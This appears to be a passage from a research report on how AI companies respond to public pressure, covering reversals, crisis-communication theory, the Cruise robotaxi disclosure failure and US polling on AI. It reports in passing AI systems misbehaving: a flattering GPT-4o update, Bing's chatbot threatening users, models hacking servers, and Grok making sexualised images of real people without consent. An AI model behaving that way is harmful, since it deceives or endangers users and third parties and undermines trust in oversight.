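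OpenAI took longer to protect people's likenesses. On 16 October, the company and the estate of Martin Luther King Jr. announced a pause on videos of King, after users had made insulting ones. Four days later, OpenAI issued a joint statement with the actor Bryan Cranston, the actors' union and several talent agencies, promising stronger protection for performers' voices and likenesses.

These critics had advantages that the Keep4o users lacked. A film studio can sue for a great deal of money, and it owns characters that OpenAI wanted to use. In December Disney agreed to license more than 200 of its characters for Sora. The new rule therefore helped OpenAI do business with its critics as well as placate them. The rule was not tested for long, because OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing the app.

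xAI moved more slowly although the harm was worse. In late December 2025 users of X, the social network that Musk also owns, were asking xAI's chatbot Grok to edit photographs of real women, and sometimes children, so that they appeared in bikinis or less. On 9 January xAI restricted image-making on X to paying subscribers. A spokesman for the British prime minister objected that this turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation.

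On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer let any user, paying or not, edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. When Reuters reporters tested Grok afterwards, it still produced sexualised images in most of their attempts, even when they told it that the person in the photograph had not consented. A reversal can fail immediately, even if the new policy stays in place, when the company does not or cannot enforce it.

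### What makes a reversal fast or slow

Companies reversed course fastest when they could switch something off or go back to an older version. Google stopped generating pictures of people, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o that it still had. Microsoft had likewise been able to take Tay offline after 16 hours. Google could not end its work on Maven as easily, because it had signed a contract and meant to fulfil it.

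Money also affects how companies respond. Gemini's feature for generating pictures of people was three weeks old and can't have earned Google much. Open-ended conversations, by contrast, were most of what Character.AI offered, and the company took more than a year from the first lawsuit over a teenager's death to stop under-18s from having them. xAI first responded to the Grok scandal by putting the feature behind a paywall, which suggests that it saw the feature as worth paying for.

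It also helps a campaign to have a clear demand, as when users told OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o. If the demand is for a company to answer for its decisions, the company can't meet it by changing a setting, and can claim to have met it already. Wu's totals combine all eight months, so they don't show whether the campaign's demands became more scattered over time, though it would be reasonable to check.

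Companies can resist pressure more easily when the public is divided. OpenAI could expect many critics of AI companions to approve when it retired GPT-4o, and Google could defend its Pentagon work to people who want the American military to have the best AI, but hardly anybody defended Grok's pictures. Regulators can push a company to change when it has little commercial reason to, as Ofcom and others probably did with xAI. Employees who object to military AI have no such regulator to turn to, and the European Union's AI Act exempts military systems.

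Six cases are too few to establish how much each condition matters. The conditions overlap, and someone who knows the outcomes can find a condition to explain almost any of them. The Grok case fits this explanation poorly, since xAI had a switch, a clear demand and a nearly united public, and still took two weeks to act. The owner's attitude may matter as much as any of these conditions.

### Other companies' failures as an argument

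Public pressure can also change companies that were not its target. For *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) interviewed 16 people from 13 companies between July and September 2023. All 16 knew how their company decided what to spend on making its AI fair and responsible, and the researchers asked them what had persuaded their employers to do more.

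All 16 brought up bad publicity, especially the fear of it, while good publicity motivated hardly anyone. Six said that having a list of other companies' public failures helped when they argued for safeguards. One recalled that "the most effective thing was pointing to failures of other companies", and a few used the AI Incident Database for this. Another explained that press attention makes lawsuits more likely, and that even a weak lawsuit can force a company to hand over embarrassing documents.

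One company's scandal can make a competitor more careful, at least when someone inside the competitor is already looking for an argument for caution. These effects rarely appear in lists of reversals, because the competitor announces nothing and has nothing to reverse.

Bad press can also discourage companies from working on responsible AI openly. One person said their company did such work but was too frightened to talk about it or do anything visible, in case a journalist found fault. Another said companies now compete to look responsible, and since nobody agrees on what is enough, "you don't have to do much". Several people had found that generative AI made managers more aware of the risks but even more eager to release products.

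Wang and colleagues recruited some participants through their own contacts and asked about efforts that had succeeded, so the interviews can't show how often a list of scandals failed to persuade anyone. The study also covered mostly banks, entertainment firms and other businesses rather than leading AI laboratories. No participant mentioned collective action by employees, although it had led Google to change course in 2018.

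### Does pressure work?

These cases can be read as evidence that changes made under pressure last. In all six, the company changed something within about three months of the first criticism, and sometimes within a day. One pledge lasted more than six years, long enough to be meaningful, and the people who got GPT-4o back could use it for another six months.

A less flattering reading is that companies give up what they can easily do without and keep what matters to them. Google paused Gemini's images of people but kept its aim of showing a range of people. It gave up follow-on work from one small military contract, then dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons when military AI became a bigger business. OpenAI delayed GPT-4o's retirement but did not cancel it.

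The second reading fits more of the evidence, but it is easy to overstate. A concession that is easy to make can still be the right one. OpenAI could restore the less flattering version of GPT-4o with little effort, and doing so removed the behaviour people had complained about. Permission-first rules for Sora mattered a lot to the studios, even if OpenAI later profited from them. Later changes also don't always prove insincerity, because a company may have good reasons to revise a promise after seven years. The stronger complaint against Google is that it did not say in its announcement that it was dropping the promise.

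We also don't know what the companies would have done if nobody had complained. OpenAI was already watching its data on the weekend of the flattering update, and might have withdrawn it a few days later anyway. Maven is stronger evidence that public pressure changed a company's decision, because Google had no obvious commercial reason to turn down further work.

A bigger difficulty in measuring how often pressure works is that failed campaigns leave less of a record. They usually end when people stop posting, without the company statement that journalists report and researchers can date when a campaign succeeds. Turner's failed campaign at Google is on record largely because he wrote about it himself, and the second Keep4o campaign is on record largely because the first had made the hashtag famous.

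Press coverage could make campaigns against AI companies seem much more successful than they are. Suppose that people start 100 campaigns and 10 succeed. If the press reports nine of the successes but only nine of the 90 failures, half of the reported campaigns will have succeeded, although the true rate is one in ten. To estimate the true rate, researchers would have to list campaigns when they begin, for example from petitions and new hashtags, and check a year later what each company had done.

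## What companies say, and whether it helps

A company under public pressure usually has to explain itself, whether or not it changes what it does. Researchers have a fairly detailed theory of what a company should say, but they developed it mostly for crises such as product recalls and industrial accidents, and the theory doesn't fit AI failures well.

### Matching the response to the blame

The communication researcher Timothy Coombs developed Situational Crisis Communication Theory around how much responsibility people attribute to a company for a crisis. The more responsible they hold it, the angrier they get, the worse they think of it, and the more likely they are to stop buying its products or warn other people against them.

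The theory sorts crises into three groups. People hardly blame the company for a victim crisis, such as a false rumour or sabotage of a product. They blame it a little for an accident, such as a technical fault, and a lot for a preventable wrong, which includes human error as well as deliberate misconduct. People blame a company more if it has a bad reputation or has had a similar crisis before, so they judge its accidents about as harshly as preventable wrongs.

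There are four kinds of response:

| Response | What the company says | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | There is no crisis, or somebody else caused it | OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam Raine's death and said he had misused it |
| Diminish | We didn't mean it, we couldn't control it, or it isn't as bad as it looks | Anthropic called its models' hacking "closer to a harness and operational failure" |
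| Rebuild | We are sorry, and we will compensate the victims | Microsoft apologised for Tay |
| Reinforce | Remember the good we have done | OpenAI said ChatGPT had urged Raine to seek help more than 100 times |

In general, the more people blame a company, the more responsibility it should accept. Denial suits a false rumour, and diminishing suits an accident at a company with a clean record. A company should apologise or pay compensation for a preventable wrong, or for an accident if its record is bad. Reinforcing only supplements the other responses.

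A full apology isn't always the safest choice, though. In experiments, apologising for an accident protected a company's reputation no better than an excuse did, as long as the company also showed concern for the victims and explained what it was doing about the problem. An apology costs more, and an unnecessary one may make people think the crisis is worse than they had thought. In any crisis, the company's first duty is to tell people how to protect themselves.

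AI failures are hard to sort into these groups. Tay was a victim crisis if users sabotaged it, an accident if the software had an unforeseen fault, and a preventable wrong if Microsoft skipped obvious precautions. Under the theory, a company bears much less responsibility for a technical error than for a human one, but most software faults can be traced to something people did or failed to do.

Prahl and Goh (2021) reviewed 23 AI failures, the companies' statements and the resulting coverage, and found that several standard responses can work. They also described a form of denial they called mirroring, in which a company blames a failure on the public's misuse of the technology. Microsoft's second statement about Tay is an example.

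### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023, the driver of a Nissan hit a woman on a pedestrian crossing in San Francisco, threw her in front of a driverless Cruise taxi and drove off. The taxi braked but hit her, and stopped with her underneath it. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so instead of staying where it was, the taxi started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

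Cruise and its parent company, General Motors (GM), hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how Cruise had dealt with regulators. The lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors and collected more than 205,000 documents. Their report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, gives an unusually detailed picture of a company in a crisis.

The first news stories, like the fire department's statement, blamed Cruise and left out the Nissan. Cruise had a 14-second video that showed the Nissan hitting the woman but ended before the dragging. Its executives became preoccupied with correcting the story. "We are drowning," one of them wrote. Shortly after midnight, staff drafted a talking point for reporters that the taxi had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the woman. This was false, but the people who drafted it did not yet know that.

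At 3:45 a.m. a director of engineering told colleagues on Cruise's internal chat that the taxi had moved again after the collision. More than 100 employees learned of the dragging before Cruise briefed government officials later that day. Cruise still did not correct its press statement and kept giving journalists an incomplete account.

In the briefings, Cruise's staff played or tried to play a full 45-second video that showed the dragging. They did not mention the dragging aloud, because they expected officials to see it and ask questions. In three of the meetings, a bad internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. Employees said they showed the video without trouble to the city's police, fire and transport departments and discussed the dragging with them.

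The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, received a copy of the video the same day. But according to NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2024), Cruise's written reports of 3 and 11 October did not describe the dragging, although the form asked for details of what happened after the crash. Cruise first described the dragging in a report on 3 November.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said the video it saw ended before the dragging and it learned of the dragging from another agency. Quinn Emanuel could not establish which video Cruise had shown the DMV. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, partly because Cruise had not disclosed the dragging.

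Cruise then stopped driving in the rest of the country too, and in November it recalled 950 cars to fix their software. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned that month. In December nine more people left over the handling of the accident, and Cruise laid off about a quarter of its staff, as Fortune (2024) reported.

Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone at Cruise had set out to deceive regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound". Cruise accepted the conclusions and said it was "profoundly remorseful" for the woman's injuries and for breaching the trust of regulators, the media and the public. But Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and GM, and it had not interviewed any of the regulators.

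In November 2024 Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The charge concerned a written report, so a bad connection could not excuse it. The admission is also hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding on intent, although the firm had said it was still reviewing documents.

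### The accident and the disclosure failure

The consequences for Cruise had different causes:

| Consequence | Amount | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement with the injured woman | $8–12 million | Accident |
| Recall of 950 cars | No figure | Accident |
| NHTSA civil penalty | $1.5 million | Disclosure failure |
| Federal criminal fine | $0.5 million | Disclosure failure |
| Suspension of California permits | No figure | Both |
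| End of the robotaxi business | No figure | Unclear |

The settlement reported by Fortune (2024) is four to six times the two federal penalties combined, so if we count only these payments, the accident cost more than the failure to disclose it. But all these sums are small for a company that had an operating loss of $3.48 billion in 2023. At that rate, about $9.5 million a day, it lost as much as the federal penalties in about five hours.

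The suspension mattered much more. Cruise might have lost its permits even if it had described the dragging on the first morning, because the DMV also cited an unreasonable risk to public safety. Quinn Emanuel disagreed and called the suspension a direct result of how senior staff had treated regulators. If Cruise had been candid, it would still have had to compensate the woman and repair the software, but it would have avoided the two federal penalties and probably kept some of its managers.

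GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024. GM (2024) cited the time and money needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market, and did not mention the accident. Cruise had lost more than $10 billion since 2016 on revenue of less than $500 million, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*, so GM might well have closed it even without the accident. But Cruise had spent much of the previous 14 months off the road. That gave Waymo time to get ahead, so the competition GM cited was partly a result of the suspension.

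Cruise began with a strong defence. Another driver had caused the first collision, and the police considered that driver most at fault. Cruise could also say that this was its first injury to a pedestrian in more than five million miles. But Cruise left out what its own car did next, which turned an accident into a preventable wrong that only Cruise could be blamed for.

### Cruise's posts and the replies

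*Navigating autonomous vehicle crashes* (Testa, Ciacci and colleagues, 2026) examined how Cruise presented the accident on X. The study covered the company's 29 posts from 2 October 2023 to June 2024 and 433 public replies. Two researchers sorted the posts by type of message, using the categories from Coombs's theory and some others. The table gives the rounded shares.

| Message | Early October | Late October | March–June 2024 |
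|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody else is to blame | 43% | 6% | 0% |
| Justification | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Benefits of driverless cars | 22% | 25% | 5% |
| Innovation | 31% | 13% | 62% |
| Full disclosure | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| Rebuilding trust | 0% | 15% | 2% |
| Cutting back operations | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| Empathy | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| Corrective action | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Apology or compensation | 0% | 0% | 0% |

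Cruise posted nothing on X from November until 19 March, so its remorse in January did not appear there.

The researchers scored the replies with software that looks words up in a list. It classed 59% as positive, 21% as negative and 20% as neutral. Trust and anticipation were the most common emotions, ahead of fear. Replies were mostly favourable in October, turned negative in April after Cruise resumed posting, and became favourable again from mid-May, when Cruise was writing about innovation and improvement. Testa and colleagues suggest that blaming others was relatively effective while responsibility was still unclear, and that the later messages helped renew confidence.

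They also say that these links are associations, not proof of cause. Favourable replies coincided with messages that suited the moment, but something else may have caused them. Cruise's cars were returning to the road that spring, which would have pleased the company's fans however it worded the news. Some of the angriest critics had probably stopped following the company by then. About 63% of the replies came on two days, 24 and 27 October, which leaves roughly 160 for all the other days, so the swings in spring reflect the replies of few people.

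The sorting is also uncertain. The researchers settled their disagreements by discussion and did not measure how often they had agreed. They describe some posts as corrective action that appear to date from late October, but their figures show no corrective action in that period. And a word list can't detect sarcasm, so it might count "great job hiding the video" as praise.

A more serious weakness in the claim that blaming others worked is that the people who replied in early October did not know about the dragging, because Cruise hadn't told the public. They were reacting to an account that made the company look better than the facts did. Regulators, who could take away the company's permits, reacted very differently once they knew about the dragging.

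### Experiments on apology, explanation and denial

Few experiments have randomly assigned people to read different company responses to an AI failure.

Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues (2025), in *Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures*, tested what happens when a company blames its customers. They gave 586 Americans a news story about an invented airline whose chatbot had failed. Depending on the version, the story blamed the airline, the chatbot, its developer or the customers. Everyone then read a statement in which the airline blamed the customers, with or without expressing empathy, and rated the airline's reputation from 1 to 7.

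| Whom the news story blamed | Reputation with empathy | Reputation without empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 4.28 | 3.96 |
| Airline, chatbot or developer | 4.29 | 3.46 |

The paper doesn't report these differences in standard deviations, but they can be estimated from its test statistics. Empathy improved the airline's reputation by about half a standard deviation when the story had blamed somebody other than the customers, and by about a fifth when it had blamed the customers too. These estimates are rough, partly because the paper is inconsistent about how it grouped the stories.

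Jimenez Barreto and colleagues conclude that blaming customers kindly can significantly reduce the damage to a company's reputation. Their experiment supports only the claim that blaming customers kindly works better than blaming them coldly. Every participant read a denial, so the experiment can't show whether an apology or silence would have worked better. It also didn't test what happens when customers learn that the accusation is false.

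PR Daily's *The best way to respond to an AI crisis* describes another experiment by Sera Choi, then a doctoral student at Colorado State University, about an invented company whose AI recruiting tool favoured men. The company either denied the problem, apologised and promised changes, or made the excuse that the tool's bias did not reflect the company's views. Denial worked worst, and the difference between the apology and the excuse was not significant. The article doesn't give effect sizes or the number of participants, so the study may have been too small to detect an advantage for the apology.

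Choi concludes that acknowledging the problem is what matters. But the tool in the story was biased, so participants may have objected to the denial only because it was false. Choi accepts that a company may be right to deny a false accusation.

There is more research on apologies by the AI itself. In the preregistered experiment *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), 162 people compared a chatbot's apologies for bias, invented information and factual errors. They generally preferred apologies that explained the mistake over routine or empathic ones, although this varied with the kind of mistake and the person. *AI Apology* (2024), a review of such research, found some support for explanations but no consensus. In one study it covers, a promise to do better restored trust more effectively than an explanation.

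These results may not apply to companies. When a chatbot gives a user the wrong date, the user wants the right one and some idea of whether to trust the next answer. But someone who reads that a company's product injured a stranger may want to know who allowed it, and a chatbot can't be held responsible for that.

### Disclosure by AI laboratories

AI developers now publish detailed reports on some of their own failures, including OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update and the hacking incidents of 2026. The Cruise case is a strong argument for publishing early, but it also suggests that late disclosure is better than none. Prosecutors let Cruise avoid a trial as long as it kept to an agreement, and their stated reasons included its internal investigation and the publication of the findings. Cruise said that publishing them would help the company and the industry learn from the accident.

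A detailed report also gives critics something to check. OpenAI's August account of the Hugging Face breach let journalists show that its staff had missed warning signs for weeks. This embarrassed OpenAI, but a company that publishes such accounts should be easier to believe the next time it says that nothing went wrong. This is an inference, because none of these experiments compared a company that disclosed its own AI failure with one whose failure was exposed by someone else.

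The case against disclosure is that most people see only the headlines. Without Anthropic's report, for instance, there would probably have been no stories about its models hacking anyone. An honest company may therefore earn some respect from specialists but make everyone else more afraid of AI, which hurts its competitors too.

Disclosure may also work as advertising, as some critics said of OpenAI's statement about Hugging Face. If promotion were the main purpose, we would expect companies to publish failures that make the model look brilliant and the staff look careful. OpenAI's statement partly fits that description. Anthropic's report, in which the company admitted a mistake by its staff, fits it poorly, as does the account of the GPT-4o update, which made ChatGPT look foolish. However, outsiders see only the failures that companies choose to publish, so they can't tell how many embarrassing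 ones remain secret.

### Warning of danger while selling the product

In spring 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeated his warning that AI could cause a "serious employment crisis". The company had just unveiled a model so powerful that it gave only a few partners access. Sam Altman of OpenAI called this "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them*. Altman runs a competitor, and OpenAI has also used alarming language, such as calling the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot".

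Anthropic has long argued that powerful AI is coming whether or not it takes part, so developers who worry about safety should be among the leaders. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the people building AI owe the public an honest account of what is coming. OpenAI has argued that releasing AI gradually gives society time to adapt.

These reasons may be sincere and still be good for business. Keeping a model from most customers means losing sales, which suggests that Anthropic believed its own warning, although exclusivity can also make a product more desirable. Warnings also create legal and moral risk, because a developer that has predicted a disaster for years can hardly claim afterwards that it was unforeseen, so a company that cared only about avoiding blame would probably say less.

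In theory, presenting AI as inevitable makes a company seem less responsible for it. If AI is coming anyway, no particular company has chosen to impose it on anybody. In Coombs's terms, this is an excuse, because it plays down the company's control over events.

The AI laboratories' message to the public may not be very good. Axios summed it up as "Get on the AI train or get left behind", and reported that a 20-year-old student felt she had to learn to use AI even if it conflicted with her ethics. Developers can gain users this way but are unlikely to gain much goodwill. Paul Argenti, who studies corporate reputation at Dartmouth College, told Axios that "tech people have never been great communicators". He thought Google and Microsoft communicated better, and recalled an early Google advertisement in which a father writes messages to his daughter.

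People who are told that AI is unstoppable may still be able to block a data centre. Axios cites a count of 48 projects, together worth more than $150 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in 2025, and suggests that consumer sentiment could fuel this opposition. But residents also object for local reasons, such as noise and electricity prices, so the count doesn't show how much the companies' messages contributed to the opposition.

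The people who write those messages may misjudge their audience. Axios' *The AI perception bubble* reports that 80% of public relations professionals said they used generative AI in their work, while half of American consumers preferred brands that keep it out of their advertising and other content. OpenAI invited online creators to a luxury retreat in New York's Hudson Valley, and those who went were criticized for promoting the company. Higgsfield, which makes AI video tools, has ten people who study the audiences of the creators it works with. It also tracks social trends to estimate the risk of backlash before a campaign.

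Sam Ogborn, a marketing strategist, told Axios that companies do worst when they "try to play both sides". A company that warns about AI while selling it can seem to be doing this, though the two are not necessarily inconsistent. Drug companies also warn people about the products they sell, but a regulator checks those warnings and decides whether the company may sell the drug at all, so patients don't have to judge whether the company is sincere.

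## Whether incidents explain the long decline in opinion of AI

Americans think worse of AI than they did in 2021. Over the same years they have read about chatbots that flirted with children, fake nude pictures of schoolgirls, and models that broke into other companies' servers, and these incidents may have caused the decline. To test that, we need to know when opinion fell, which requires polling on the same question over time. Our World in Data points out that such polling is rare because most surveys of AI are run only once.

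### When opinion fell

Pew Research Center has the longest survey series. Its latest round, *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a yearly survey run with Bentley University. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 adults by telephone in March. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) tracks emotions, including anger.

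| Survey | Answer | Share giving it |
|---|---|---|
| Pew | More concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life | 37% (Nov 2021), 38% (Dec 2022), 52% (Aug 2023), 51% (Aug 2024), 50% (June 2025), 52% (June 2026) |
| Bentley-Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (May 2026) |
| Quinnipiac | AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) |
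| Rutgers | Angry about AI | 19% (late 2024), 30% (August 2026) |

On Pew's question, opinion of AI declined in a single step. Concern rose by 14 points between December 2022 and the start of August 2023, and has stayed within two points of that new level since. Google's pictures of the Founding Fathers, the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, Meta's rules for its chatbots and Grok's sexualised images all came later, and none of them visibly changed this average.

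OpenAI had released ChatGPT two weeks before the December 2022 poll. Over the next eight months there were some incidents, such as Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatening its users, but AI researchers also published open letters warning of disaster, and many people used a capable chatbot for the first time. Pew's wording was slightly different in 2021, when the question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained what they were. Pew had adopted the present wording by December 2022, so the change doesn't affect the step over those eight months.

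Opinion of AI also worsened in Switzerland. For *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), Baumann, Urman and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 Swiss residents before ChatGPT's launch and about 1,500 after it, asking about the use of AI in important decisions. The share who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and support for leaving decisions to humans alone rose from 18% to 26%. Two surveys can't separate the effect of the launch from that of other events between them. But they make it less likely that the American shift had a cause specific to the US, and they suggest that people can turn against AI when it becomes part of their everyday lives, even without a particular scandal.

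Gallup's figures fit a long decline less well. The share of respondents who thought AI did more harm than good fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025, which Gallup describes as two years of improving attitudes, then rose by eight points in a year. Comparing 2025 with 2026 therefore shows a sharp decline in opinion, even though opinion in 2026 was almost the same as in 2023. If incidents steadily worsened opinion, it should not have improved in 2024 and early 2025, when there were many incidents.

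Young adults are the exception. Among people aged 18 to 29, the share who thought AI did more harm than good was 30% in 2023, then 27%, 36% and 47% in later surveys. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 55% of under-30s were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, the first time a majority had been.

Quinnipiac found an 11-point rise in the share expecting more harm than good from AI, over a period in which Pew found almost no change. The choice of answers probably explains much of the difference. Pew lets people say they are equally concerned and excited, and 37% do, while Quinnipiac offers no middle answer. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share giving no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, and the share expecting more good than harm fell from 38% to 34%. So as much as seven points of the rise may have come from people who previously had no opinion.

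Pew's question also doesn't measure how strongly people feel, so someone who was mildly worried in 2023 and is furious now would give the same answer both times. The Rutgers figures on anger suggest that quite a few people's feelings have intensified in this way. Morning Consult's figures suggest the same, with the share of Americans who do not trust AI at all rising from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026.

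The present level of opinion is much less disputed than the trend. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys from March to October 2026, and negative views were more common than positive ones in all five. In Pew's survey, they were more than five times as common. In an Ipsos survey, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% "extremely good". Roser included only surveys that choose people at random, because polls that anyone can sign up for can be badly wrong. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 thought the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew put the same question to a random sample, it got 3%.

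### Trust in ten AI brands

Yearly polls are too far apart to test whether particular incidents matter. Morning Consult asks about AI brands every day, so Laughlin could track trust in them month by month. Net trust is the share of respondents who trust a brand to do the right thing minus the share who don't. The average across ten brands was 6.2 in January 2025, rose to about 12 in October, and fell to 8.5 by April 2026.

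Trust was higher in October 2025 than in January, which is hard to explain if incidents drive opinion of AI. In April, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. In August, Reuters published Meta's rules on romantic conversations with children, and Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI.

Laughlin gives each brand's change between April 2025 and April 2026. These changes average −1.4 points, so the average stood at about 9.9 in April 2025. Most of the climb had therefore happened by then, before the worst of that year's incidents. Trust rose more slowly through the summer, and the incidents may have slowed it. But the average in April 2026 was only slightly worse than in April 2025, and better than in January 2025.

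Laughlin notes that the fall after October coincided with bad headlines about AI-attributed layoffs, mental-health and privacy incidents involving chatbots, and deepfakes. Because the layoffs and the incidents were in the news together, we can't use their timing to determine which of them mattered. Similar incidents had been in the news in August, apparently without stopping the rise. Laughlin also measures the fall from the highest month in the series, and any series that fluctuates will fall after its highest point, even without bad news.

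The size of the fall is also uncertain. A breakdown by audience in the same report gives average net trust of 11.7 for March and April 2026 together. If that is right, trust hardly fell. That figure and the 8.5 for April presumably use different brands or weights, since otherwise trust in March would have been about 15, well above the October peak. A chart of individual brands for the same two months supports the 8.5, since on average 25% trusted a brand and 17% did not.

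The changes for individual brands are a better test, since each company had a different year. The table covers seven of the ten:

| Brand | Change in net trust, April 2025 to April 2026 | Best-known trouble around that time |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | +6.0 | Google was a defendant in lawsuits over Character.AI |
| Anthropic | +1.4 | Dispute with the Pentagon |
| OpenAI | −2.2 | Lawsuits over suicides; Pentagon contract |
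| Character.AI | −2.5 | Lawsuits over suicides |
| Meta AI | −5.0 | Rules allowing romantic conversations with children |
| Perplexity, an AI search engine | −5.4 | Copyright lawsuits |
| xAI | −5.5 | Grok's sexualised images |

xAI and Meta fit the idea that incidents destroy trust. Perplexity doesn't, because it lost as much trust as xAI without any scandal of comparable fame. Character.AI, whose product parents blamed for the deaths of their children, lost less than half as much. It is less familiar than Meta, but that can't be the whole reason, since xAI is less familiar still. About 80% of Americans have no opinion of xAI, which makes a fall of 5.5 points among the whole population remarkably large.

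The changes for OpenAI and Anthropic are too small to interpret. Morning Consult interviews between 700 and 5,000 people a month about each brand. Even with 5,000, the margin of error on a year's change would be about 3 points for OpenAI and 2 for Anthropic. So there is no clear sign that the Pentagon dispute, which sent Claude to the top of Apple's App Store, changed trust in either company over the year, although it could have had a brief effect.

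Comparing groups of people is more informative than comparing dates. Democrats' net trust fell from above 12 in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, while Republicans' stayed near 18. Voters of both parties lived through the same layoffs and could read about the same incidents, so either they heard different versions of the news or something else lowered Democrats' trust.

The comparison with other countries weakens the incident explanation most. Over the year to April 2026, net trust in ChatGPT rose by 11 points in Indonesia, 9.9 in India and 8.2 in Brazil. It also rose by 4 to 5 points in South Korea, France, Germany and Spain. It fell in Australia (−6.5), Canada (−3.1) and the United States (−1.4).

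Laughlin concludes that distrust is concentrated in the rich English-speaking countries. This roughly matches how much people trust AI in each country, although people in Sweden and the Netherlands trust ChatGPT about as little as people in Britain do. It fits changes in trust less well, because trust in ChatGPT rose by 4.6 points in Britain, where the prime minister's office became involved in the Grok scandal, and trust in Gemini rose in all four of the English-speaking countries Laughlin compared.

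People outside the United States could read about many of the same incidents. Indonesia's government went further than most and blocked Grok, yet Indonesians' trust in ChatGPT rose by 11 points that year. If hearing about incidents were enough to turn people against AI, trust should not have risen. The American press may have covered the lawsuits much more heavily, or rapid adoption may be hiding the incidents' effect abroad. But in either case, some further difference between the countries, rather than the incidents themselves, would explain most of the difference in opinion.

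Other international surveys also show that pessimism about AI is limited to some countries. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). The share of people worldwide who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025 (Stanford HAI, 2026, *AI Index Report 2026*).

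### Polls before and after the hacking incidents

The hacking incidents of summer 2026 should be a good test, because they were alarming and close together, and pollsters were frequently asking about AI. But several of the repeated surveys ended shortly before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. Pew's closed on 28 June. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) put identical questions to about 1,300 people in the spring and again in the summer, but its second round ended on 19 July. Both surveys would make good baselines for a poll this winter.

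Rutgers measured anger about AI in August, after the disclosure, but its earlier figure is from late 2024, so most of the 11-point rise could have come before the hacking. Quinnipiac asked an identical question four months before the disclosure and about two months after it. In March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reports 53%. Both polls found 34% expecting more good than harm. If the September poll was as precise as the March one, the margin of error on the change is about 4.7 points, so a lasting rise of more than about 3 points in the share expecting more harm than good is unlikely.

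That result is informative but narrow. A break-in at a company that hosts AI models doesn't obviously affect anyone's daily life, and a person could be badly frightened by it and still find ChatGPT useful. About two months had also passed since the break-in, longer than most attitudes took to recover after the Tempe crash.

Other autumn polls show that the public was worried, but not that it had become more worried. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, most Americans feared that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Pessimism outweighed optimism, although people were hopeful about scientific advances. The public wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

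*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported a poll of 2,140 adults conducted from 24 to 28 September by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. Of those polled, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly.

Comparing such figures with earlier polls can mislead when the pollsters, samples and wording differ. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes a Fox News survey from January in which 59% thought AI was moving too quickly. This would suggest a rise of five points by September, but the two polls differed in all three respects. The same kind of comparison can make fear appear to fall. In March, 80% told Quinnipiac they were very or somewhat concerned about AI. In September, 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but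 that question is about something much more extreme.

In September, after two months of headlines about rogue AI, Quinnipiac also asked Americans whether they worried more about humans using AI to do harm or about autonomous AI agents doing harm. More people still chose humans using AI, by 52% to 33%.

YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which draws on a poll of 18–21 September, offers some evidence that worry rose. YouGov's respondents come from an opt-in panel, the method Roser avoided, though a steady bias would distort the level of worry more than the trend. A larger problem is that a rise in September could be a response to the hacking, to AI company leaders' warnings, or to the political dispute about those warnings. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that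 the leaders were themselves calling for a slowdown and that President Trump was opposing one.

### Jobs, electricity, companies, politics and experience

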